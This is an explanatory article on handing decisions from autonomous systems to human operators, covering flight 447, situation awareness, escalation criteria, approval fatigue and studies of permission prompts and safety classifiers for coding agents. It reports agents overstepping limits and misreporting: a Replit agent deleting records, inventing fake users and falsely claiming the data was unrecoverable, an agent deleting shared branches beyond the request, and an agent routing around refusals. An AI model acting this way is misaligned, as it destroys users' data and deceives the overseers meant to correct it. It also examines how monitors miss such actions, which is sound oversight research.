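# Handing critical decisions from an autonomous system to a person: alerts, timing and shared situation awareness

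## What it means to put a person in the loop

Many machines now work by themselves and turn to a person only for decisions that they cannot make or that their designers do not want them to make. A car steers itself along a motorway and hands back the wheel at roadworks. A software agent works for an hour, then stops to ask whether it may delete some files. The person who responds, the operator, may be a driver, a pilot, a soldier or an office worker. Psychologists and engineers have studied such arrangements for more than forty years, at first mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Nearly all their work deals with the difficulty that operators are called on rarely and at a bad moment, after having had little to do.

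Air France flight 447 is a well-documented example. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board and cruised on autopilot at 35,000 feet. At about 2:00 UTC the next day, the captain gave his seat to a relief co-pilot, and he left the cockpit soon afterwards. At 2:10:05, the airspeed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up much too hard for that altitude. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer gave enough lift to carry it. When the captain returned about a minute and a half after the alarm, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

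The French accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed this from the flight recorders and published their final report in July 2012. They found that the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and that all three displays agreed again about a minute after the alarm. The fault that the autopilot could not handle was therefore largely over before the captain reached the cockpit, but the crew never recovered their understanding of what the aircraft was doing.

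### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, defines three levels of human control. A robot with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot selects and attacks targets without any human involvement.

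The same division fits other machines, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate it in terms of causes. A system with a person in the loop produces nothing without that person, while a system with a person on the loop can run without them, though they can change or stop what it does. An older and influential scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At one, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that these levels differ in kind. In practice, if the operator is asleep, the computer does nothing at the first level but acts at the second.

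One person can be in the loop and on the loop at the same time. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (a gate), picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though a human may have set the brake's sensitivity beforehand. A handover can also move someone from one role to the other without warning. The pilots of flight 447 were on the loop until 2:10:05. A second later they had to fly the plane themselves, with no better information than before.

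A person who must approve every action is in the loop in the full causal sense, even if they click "approve" by habit and check nothing. Baum and Laux therefore reserve "oversight" for people whose position and preparation let them watch and intervene, which makes it a form of being on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interfaces for supervising AI agents, uses the term the same way. This seems a little strict, since a careful approver surely oversees something, and Baum and Laux do allow one person to fill both roles. But the warning about habitual approval is sound, because requiring approval makes the system pause without ensuring that the person thinks about the action.

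Two of these terms have second meanings that can cause confusion. The glossary of the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "on the loop" for systems so fast or so busy that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens; the person can only switch the system off or adjust it afterwards. Human Rights Watch classes weapons supervised this loosely as out of the loop in practice. Psychologists use "out of the loop" for the tendency of people who work with automation to be slower to notice that it has gone wrong, and slower to understand the problem once they have noticed. This out-of-the-loop problem can affect someone who is formally in the loop.

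In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions, each of which gave the person a different job. In aviation, the person was there to prevent accidental harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise an attack. In machine learning, people labelled examples for training, often the ones the system was least certain about. Someone who uses an AI agent today inherits all three jobs, because they are supposed to catch its mistakes and approve its consequential actions, and their clicks may help to train later versions.

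Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" now does more harm than good. They go back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control, in which a human sets goals for an automatic system and steps in when it goes wrong. Sheridan drew an actual circuit in which sensors feed a controller, the controller moves the machinery, and the sensors register the result, and he extended that circuit to include a person. Being "kept in the loop" by a colleague, by contrast, means getting the news, usually with no duty to act on it. Wilson and colleagues say most AI decision systems have no return path, so "human in the loop" reassures the public while describing nothing. The objection applies most strongly to software that ranks loan or job applicants. Cars and aircraft do have control loops, and there the distinction is more useful for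 diagnosing problems, because an operator can still be part of the control loop but no longer be informed about what is happening.

### What the operator has to be aware of

A person in the loop needs what researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The National Academies review cites her later analysis, in which 47 studies found that situation awareness predicted performance.

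The pilots of Flight 447 had problems with situation awareness at each level. At the first level, perception, the drop in the displayed speed was far less conspicuous than the autopilot alarm, so they reacted to the alarm. Later a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA thinks they may not have picked it out because another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before it. Their understanding was also incomplete. Within about ten seconds of the autopilot alarm, both had correctly called out a problem with the speeds, but neither connected it with the written procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot at the controls may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. The pilots also failed to foresee the stall, although a steep climb at that height uses up speed very quickly.

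The captain was in a worse position, one that any recalled operator will recognise. He returned to a noisy cockpit with 2 minutes and 46 seconds left, and the instruments showed only current readings. To make sense of them, he needed to know what had happened in the previous minute and a half. The BEA notes that he would have had to question his colleagues, and that the urgency prevented this.

When more than one party is at work, they also need awareness in common. Endsley distinguishes team awareness, the degree to which each member knows what their own job requires, from shared awareness, the degree to which members "possess the same SA on shared SA requirements". SA is situation awareness, so shared awareness means having the same understanding of the things they both need to know. A surgeon and an anaesthetist do not need to know everything about each other's work, but both need the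 same understanding of how much blood the patient has lost.

An operator and a machine can fail to share an understanding of the situation even when the information exists. On flight 447, the aircraft's monitoring reacted to the inconsistent speeds by changing the flight-control rules. The pilots received messages about the consequences, but none saying that the speeds were unreliable. One message mentioned a maximum speed, which may have encouraged the fear of flying too fast. Then the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer, reappeared in a different mode, with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The two pilots had just agreed that they needed to descend, but neither called out the change. The BEA thinks it likely that the pilot flying followed the bars, perhaps taking them for a guide back to his cruising level.

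The crew of flight 447 lacked so much else that an invented case shows the point more clearly. A self-driving car has an exact fix on every vehicle around it, and its driver has just heard on the radio that the bridge ahead is closed. The car's planned route crosses the bridge, so it asks for permission to move left. The driver says yes, assuming the car is about to turn off. Both have good information and the question was clear, but the approval is worthless because the route the driver assumed is not the one the car is following.

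The National Academies committee expects people and AI systems to frequently understand a situation differently, because they gather information through different sensors and interpret it with very different models of the world. The committee also says that each side needs a current picture of the task, the other party, and itself. For a machine, a picture of itself means tracking its own performance and limits. Without this, it cannot detect when it needs help.

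### Why better machines make the call harder to answer

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the operator's predicament, describes process plants where computers had taken over the routine running and people stood by for trouble. Bainbridge starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and want to remove them. These designers also make errors, which become a major source of trouble for the people running the plant. The operator is also left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

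What is left is mainly watching and taking over, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring is in effect a beginner, who takes control exactly when the process is behaving oddly. Knowledge fades in the same way. The operator also needs a feel for the current state of the plant, and this takes time to acquire: in plants run by hand, she noted, operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. (The relief co-pilot on flight 447 had been in his seat for less than eleven minutes when the autopilot let go.)

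Watching is no easier, because even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, as experiments going back to 1950 had shown. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The most serious problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check its work, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest spending on training.

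Endsley later summarized decades of such findings as what she calls the automation conundrum. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she says roughly that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. More automation can mean more automated functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation or longer sequences of automated tasks. She also cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing.

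A more reliable machine can make the whole system safer even if its operator becomes a much poorer backup. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator rescues nine failures out of ten. One failure then goes unrescued every 10,000 hours. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable but the operator, out of practice, rescues only half of the failures, one goes unrescued every 20,000 hours. A designer who still assumes the old rescue rate will overestimate safety fivefold. And when the purpose of calling on a person is to get a human judgement on a moral question, the machine's reliability elsewhere does not make up for a bad answer.

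Endsley's 2023 paper adds five ironies specific to AI. The first is that AI is still not that intelligent. That judgement was about the systems of early 2023, including ChatGPT, and is now out of date. The other four get worse as AI improves, so they still apply. The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people can understand it, particularly if it changes after they have learned how it behaves. The more capable it is, the less people compensate for its weak spots, partly because they misjudge their own awareness. Across 37 studies, how aware people thought they were had little relation to how aware they actually were. The more intelligent the AI is, the harder it is to find its limits and biases, which also affect the judgement of the person meant to correct them. And the more natural its language, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it, because fluent prose leaves out the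 usual clues, such as where a claim came from. Endsley told an interviewer for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that this matters little when the stakes are low, as with a film recommendation.

### When the plan itself keeps changing

All of this assumes a machine whose job doesn't change. An autopilot's modes can be confusing, but there is a fixed list of them. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that this assumption fails for AI agents, which break down a goal into steps and revise the steps as they go. They identify three things the operator cannot be sure of: what the agent will do next, how well founded its fluent reports are, and whether it will stay the same between sessions, since a model update, new tools or an altered memory may change it.

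Suppose an operator and an agent agree at ten o'clock to tidy a customer database. By eleven the agent has settled on a rule for spotting duplicates, and at half past it asks to delete 4,000 records. The two may still agree about the current state of the database, but they no longer agree about which records will be gone by noon, or whether thoroughness or caution should win when the two conflict. Lou and colleagues call agreement on these points "projection congruence", meaning that both sides expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. On their account, it has to be maintained throughout the work, because even a good briefing at the start becomes outdated.

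They also suggest that the usual remedies can backfire, since repeated updates can amplify a divergence and real oversight can be lost even when awareness is shared. This part is a theoretical argument and research agenda, not backed by an experiment, and among other questions they leave open how to measure projection congruence. The more modest claim, that an operator's picture of an agent's plan goes out of date, needs little experimental support.

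### The steps of the task

Anyone who sets up or judges such an arrangement faces a sequence of problems, and flight 447 ran into most of them. Someone has to choose which decisions go to a person. The operator then has to stay aware through the hours when the machine needs no help. When it does need help, an alert has to get the operator's attention and direct it to the right problem. On flight 447, the cavalry charge alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected but not why. If the person is resting or elsewhere, somebody has to recall them, which on flight 447 took a little under a minute from the first call. They then have to be told quickly what happened in their absence and what is happening now. The machine has to wait for an answer, and an aircraft cannot stop while it waits, so the designer needs a tolerable fallback in case no usable answer comes in time. Last, someone has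 to test whether the operator's judgement ever changes the outcome, because the records look the same whether an operator approves everything automatically or checks and finds nothing wrong.

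## Choosing which decisions to put to a person, and how often

Engineers had decided years before flight 447 when its autopilot would hand over control. Designers of AI agents have far more freedom to decide this. An agent that can delete files, send email and spend money could ask before every step or never ask at all, and making the model more capable does not determine how often it should ask. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate design choice, separate from the system's capability. Much of that choice concerns escalation, in which the machine puts a decision to a person instead of making it itself. The designer has to choose what triggers an escalation and judge how often it can happen before the operator stops reading the questions.

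### What makes a decision worth asking about

Published escalation schemes are worded differently but overlap a good deal. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, organisations should require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and anything beyond a limit the user has set, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who compare such rules in a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for building rules into an agent's reasoning, has the agent stop and ask when a rule forbids the action outright, when nobody could undo it, or when the agent cannot tell whether the rules permit it. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for messages from agents to people, adds cases where the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its allotted steps.

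All of these lists include irreversibility, because the only harm from a mistake that can be undone is the trouble of undoing it. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that irreversible steps deserve even more caution than their expected loss implies. The argument comes from the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who in 1994 compared an irreversible commitment under uncertainty to exercising a financial option. Whoever commits gives up the chance to wait and learn more, and a one-off calculation leaves out the value of that chance. Suppose an agent thinks that an old customer table is no longer in use. It could delete the table now, or rename it, see whether anyone complains, and delete it in a month. Deleting now might be slightly better on average, but renaming lets the agent restore the table if someone still needs it.

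Scope covers both how much an action affects and how far it goes beyond the request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026 by the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the company's incident log. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's computer. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

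Uncertainty is the most obvious trigger. In A2H, the agent asks a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold. Novelty needs a separate trigger because confidence scores are least reliable in situations unlike those the system has encountered before. This may be why Singapore's list includes outlier behaviour, which an outside monitor can detect even when the agent's confidence is high.

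One reason to ask less often is that every question takes the operator's time and may hold up the work. Some questions also take more effort to answer well than others. In interviews, Anthropic's engineers said they tended to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check, along with low-stakes and boring ones. Most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual way to combine these criteria. The system blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Depending on what the lists cover, the remainder could be small. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that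 asked only about those would raise roughly eight questions in a 1,000-step job. However, Claude judged each action in isolation, and steps that look harmless individually can together lead to an outcome nobody wanted.

### Decisions that belong to a person whatever the odds

Under all of these criteria, the operator's role is to catch the machine's mistakes, so a sufficiently accurate machine would no longer need an operator's decision. But some of the reasons for putting moral choices to a person have nothing to do with accuracy.

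One such reason is to obtain a person's authority. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells the case of an entrepreneur building software with a coding agent from Replit. He set limits and wrote the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up four thousand fake users to cover the damage, and told him wrongly that nobody could recover the data. Huang argues that people authorise tasks, software asks permission for single operations, and the harm occurs at the level of outcomes. An approval log might list 47 approvals without indicating what they led to. If the point of asking is to obtain somebody's authority, the question has to describe the outcome, which "May I run this command?" does not do.

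Responsibility is another reason to put a decision to a person. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that a human must make the final decision in regulatory, ethical and legal matters, and that companies should name that person and let them stop the process without penalty. A company might, however, name someone mainly to have someone to blame. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 use of "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Leiva's conditions distinguish a responsible operator from a crumple zone, and an operator with four seconds to respond and no power to refuse does not meet them.

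Contested values are a third reason to put a decision to a person. The choice between a longer life and a less painful one depends on what the patient wants, so there is no outside standard by which a machine could be 98% right. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored an AI agent for planning end-of-life care. Participants imagined an agent with little autonomy as a conversation partner that would help them work out their own priorities, and one with more autonomy as a legal proxy that would uphold their earlier wishes if relatives disagreed or they could no longer speak. A system acting as a proxy can respect a person's authority without interrupting them at the critical moment, provided that somebody asked about their wishes beforehand.

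Whether an action counts as risky depends partly on who is judging. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 actions of a coding agent while playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The reviewers were simulated, and real ones might agree more or less. Still, a company that wants its agent to ask about "risky" actions has to specify whose judgment of risk the agent should follow.

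The case against relying on people is that they also make mistakes and defer to machines. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, occurs in many settings. The Straits Times mentions students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency, and a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

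How much this objection matters depends on why the machine asked. If it asked in order to catch errors, a better checker should replace an operator who misses most of them. If the decision is the operator's by right, poor accuracy does not disqualify them, just as a patient may refuse a treatment that every doctor would recommend. But their consent means little if they only defer to the machine, so the designer has to ask in a way that draws out their own view. Confusing the two purposes leads to bad designs, such as having someone approve shell commands all day because "a human must decide", or letting a machine settle a question of values because it scored well on past cases.

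### When a question is worth its cost

Where the aim is to catch errors, the choice reduces to arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through, r the chance that the person catches it, and c the cost of asking. A machine that acts alone has an expected loss of p × L. If it asks, the operator pays c for certain, and the error still gets through with probability p × (1 − r), so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Asking is cheaper whenever

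p × L × r > c.

For an action with p = 0.02, L = 1,000 and c = 5, with L and c in the same unit, asking a reviewer who catches 90% of errors prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 18, more than three times c. With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the figure is 2.72, which is less than c, so the machine should go ahead without asking. The break-even catch rate in this example is 25%. A large enough loss can justify asking even a weak reviewer. At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking becomes worthwhile once L exceeds about 1,840.

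The formula leaves out the harm done when an operator refuses sound actions, which belongs in the cost of asking, c. If the operator wrongly refuses one sound action in twenty, and each refusal costs 20, c rises from 5 to about 6. That makes little difference here, but the harm would matter a great deal with an operator who refuses actions to look vigilant.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler version in which the person never errs. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L. With the numbers above, that threshold is 99.5%, so an agent that is 98% sure should ask. Allowing for the catch rate changes the threshold to 1 − c/(r × L), which is 99.4% for the good reviewer and 96.3% for the poor one, so the same agent should ask the good reviewer but not the poor one.

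They also tested whether language models follow any such rule. Eight models, none among today's strongest, predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model saw how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, made its prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate the decision to a person. The researchers calculated the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act or escalate. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. Llama 3.3 tended to escalate even at the highest accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a company that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how often its staff are interrupted.

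The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Training helped with the arithmetic. After practice on worked examples, one model chose correctly in essentially every case when given the accuracy figure. Without the figure it made one up, and its score dropped to about 84%. An error in p does as much damage as an error in r. If the agent in the example puts its chance of error at 0.5% when it is really 2%, it values the question at 4.5 even with the good reviewer. That is less than 5, so it does not ask.

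### How many dangerous commands people catch

The 13.6% in the example comes from an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about how they responded to the dangerous command.

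Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). In auto mode, a classifier (a separate AI model that checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it) replaces the person. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This loss of scrutiny over many similar requests is called approval fatigue. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Under the rule, the question worth 18 with a good reviewer is worth 3.4 with a tester early in a session and 1 with a tester after 50 or more prompts.

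The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. Having a person check every command as well would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, but it would have interrupted somebody every time. The 13.6% therefore overstates what the person adds, because the classifier also caught most of the commands that testers caught.

These numbers should be read with caution, partly because Anthropic makes the product and published the comparison to explain a change in its default settings. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own work is at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the reported decline compares different people at different points, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. However, the planted command should have been easier to catch because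 it was blatant and the testers knew they were being evaluated. The real catch rate could plausibly be several times higher, but it would have to be near 90% to match the classifier.

The classifier's record is more mixed than the 89% figure suggests. In a test described in its March article, Anthropic ran an earlier version on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 25%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. Its fast first stage blocks readily, and on its own it missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic added a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags, accepting more misses in exchange for far fewer false blocks. Every escalation system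 has to balance missed problems against false alarms, which wear down an operator's trust and patience.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a command as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. This is another case of the authority problem, and the person who gave the instruction is better placed than any classifier to know what they meant. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users check important changes to live systems themselves.

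People caught a larger share of bad actions in a study by an independent researcher than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent handling everyday tasks. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these, letting through 96 of 238, while an automated reviewer stopped roughly 54%. Several differences could explain the gap between the two groups of people. Yan's prompts described everyday consequences in ordinary language, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests were bad, so participants had reason to stay alert. Bad requests are rare in real work, so Anthropic's set-up is more realistic in that respect. The two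 studies suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on how the designer asks, and that a figure from one setting should not be applied to another.

### What operators do in daily use

Data from actual use are consistent with habitual approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; the March article gave 93%. The rate alone is weak evidence, because if 97% of commands were fine, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, since people have opinions about how to do a job and few about the exact wording of a command. But they do show that the same users object when they can judge the question.

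Many users also set up the agent so that it asks them less often or not at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some kinds of shell command, and nearly all of those users had a rule so broad that it allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble involving agents and people's files, and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt lacked useful information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

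Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which a person approved each action, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model did the grading. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but this comparison is weaker evidence.

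Experienced users let an agent run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. In the terms used earlier, they were moving from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, and argues that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving each step.

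That may well be right, but interruption is a crude measure of oversight. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and neither is quite the same as stopping something dangerous. People who reach 750 sessions are also those for whom the tool worked well. The study covers one company's products, and Claude itself did the classifying.

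Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Requests for approval before an action made up 11% of stops.

### Why asking about everything can be worse

If each question makes the operator slightly worse at answering the next, the cost of asking extends past the moment of the question. Turan's paper models this. In the simulation, a guard gives each of the 125 actions a risk score, lets through those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests have come before:

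reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C)

C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything for the first C reviews. Each review after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20% at 40 reviews past capacity. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th review and reaches the floor at the 65th. If the guard sends all 125 actions for review, the catch rate is 20% for the last 61.

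Moving the threshold changes how many actions the guard sends, and dangerous ones can slip through in two ways. A guard that asks rarely will allow some by itself. If it asks constantly, more of them reach the reviewer, but the reviewer is worn out. The total is lowest somewhere in between. Turan ran the simulation for three capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
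|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 does better with about 80 requests than with all 125. Applying the formula to the earlier example shows why. Suppose the reviewer is five requests past capacity and so catches 90% of errors. The next question is worth 18 and costs 5, but asking it also makes the reviewer less reliable on every later request. If 35 more requests are waiting, each with the same 2% chance of a loss of 1,000, reliability on each falls by two percentage points. That loses 0.4 per request, or 14 in all. The total cost of the question is 19, so the agent should not ask it.

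This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and the paper acknowledges that this choice leads almost directly to the result that asking too often backfires. Only three language-model personas judged any actions, and they measured disagreement about risk, not tiredness. The high failure rates in the table partly reflect a deliberately hard set of actions on which the guard did poorly. The curve also generously assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% when fresh. The testers' decline supports the general direction of the curve, but no one has yet measured its slope for real reviewers or whether a night's sleep or a short break resets it.

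### Getting more from fewer questions

One way to cut the number of questions is to have the person settle them in advance. In Yan's study, a second group did this by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still faced most of the decisions later, and they mostly approved them. This group stopped only about 40% of the actions that went too far, against about 60% for those who approved everything one by one. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. Standing rules save attention only if people are willing to choose "allow" or "never" in advance, and these participants, given abstract categories, mostly were not.

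Another way is to make each answer more likely to catch an error. The Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy reports in *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?* that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose requiring operators to state their reasons before they approve something, except in minor cases. This raises both the catch rate and the cost, so we can use the rule to check when it is worthwhile. If giving reasons doubles the cost in the example from 5 to 10, the operator has to catch more than half of the errors to justify that cost.

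Agents can also find some answers themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one operator, each lacking a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. An agent can search old records, ask, or get on with work that does not depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After each failure the chance for the next search falls, first to 17%, then to 10% and then to 6%.

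In the model, an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the operator and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The best question for the operator to take next depends on all the questions waiting, so scores that each agent computes for itself cannot produce the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other cut total cost by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the operator always answers correctly, so it accounts for waiting but not fatigue.

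Many designers expect to relax the rules as an agent proves reliable. Bengio and colleagues call this graduated autonomy, and it seems reasonable if the evidence of reliability is sound. A long run of approvals is poor evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, only for the agent to try another route, and could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. A system that learns from repeated approvals would count the operator's fatigue as evidence of its own reliability. Checking what the approved actions did, or planting known errors among the requests, gives a better basis for asking the operator less often.

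## Keeping the operator aware while the machine works

When a machine prompts its operator less often, the operator has less to do, and people with little to do lose track of what is happening. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes three jobs that automation tends to leave for people. A supervisor oversees a computer that runs the process, and takes over when it makes a mistake. A monitor scans displays for a critical event, such as a temperature needle leaving its normal range. A passive information processor follows decisions that a computer or a colleague has made, and accepts or rejects them. Someone who approves an AI agent's commands is a passive information processor. Kaber and Endsley think people are badly suited to all three jobs.

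### How a supervisor drifts away

Some of the drift takes minutes and some takes years, and attention declines first. The half-hour limit on watching that Bainbridge cited comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied radar watchkeeping for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare double steps. Psychologists call the decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Automation makes this decline more likely because it makes real problems rare and often gives the operator more displays to scan.

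Operators can lose their understanding of a situation even while they are watching it. A pilot flying by hand has to predict where the aircraft will go in order to move the controls, and finds out within seconds if the prediction was wrong. A pilot watching the autopilot can read the same numbers without using them. Similarly, a passenger who has ridden to a friend's house ten times may still be unable to drive there.

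Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to isolate this effect in an experiment published in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules and recommends an answer. The experiment had five levels of automation. At the lowest, participants decided everything themselves. At the second, the system recommended and they chose. At the third, it acted once they agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless they vetoed it. Under full automation, they could only watch. Endsley and Kiris measured awareness by asking participants questions about the situation. Then the expert system failed, participants had to decide unaided, and the researchers timed them.

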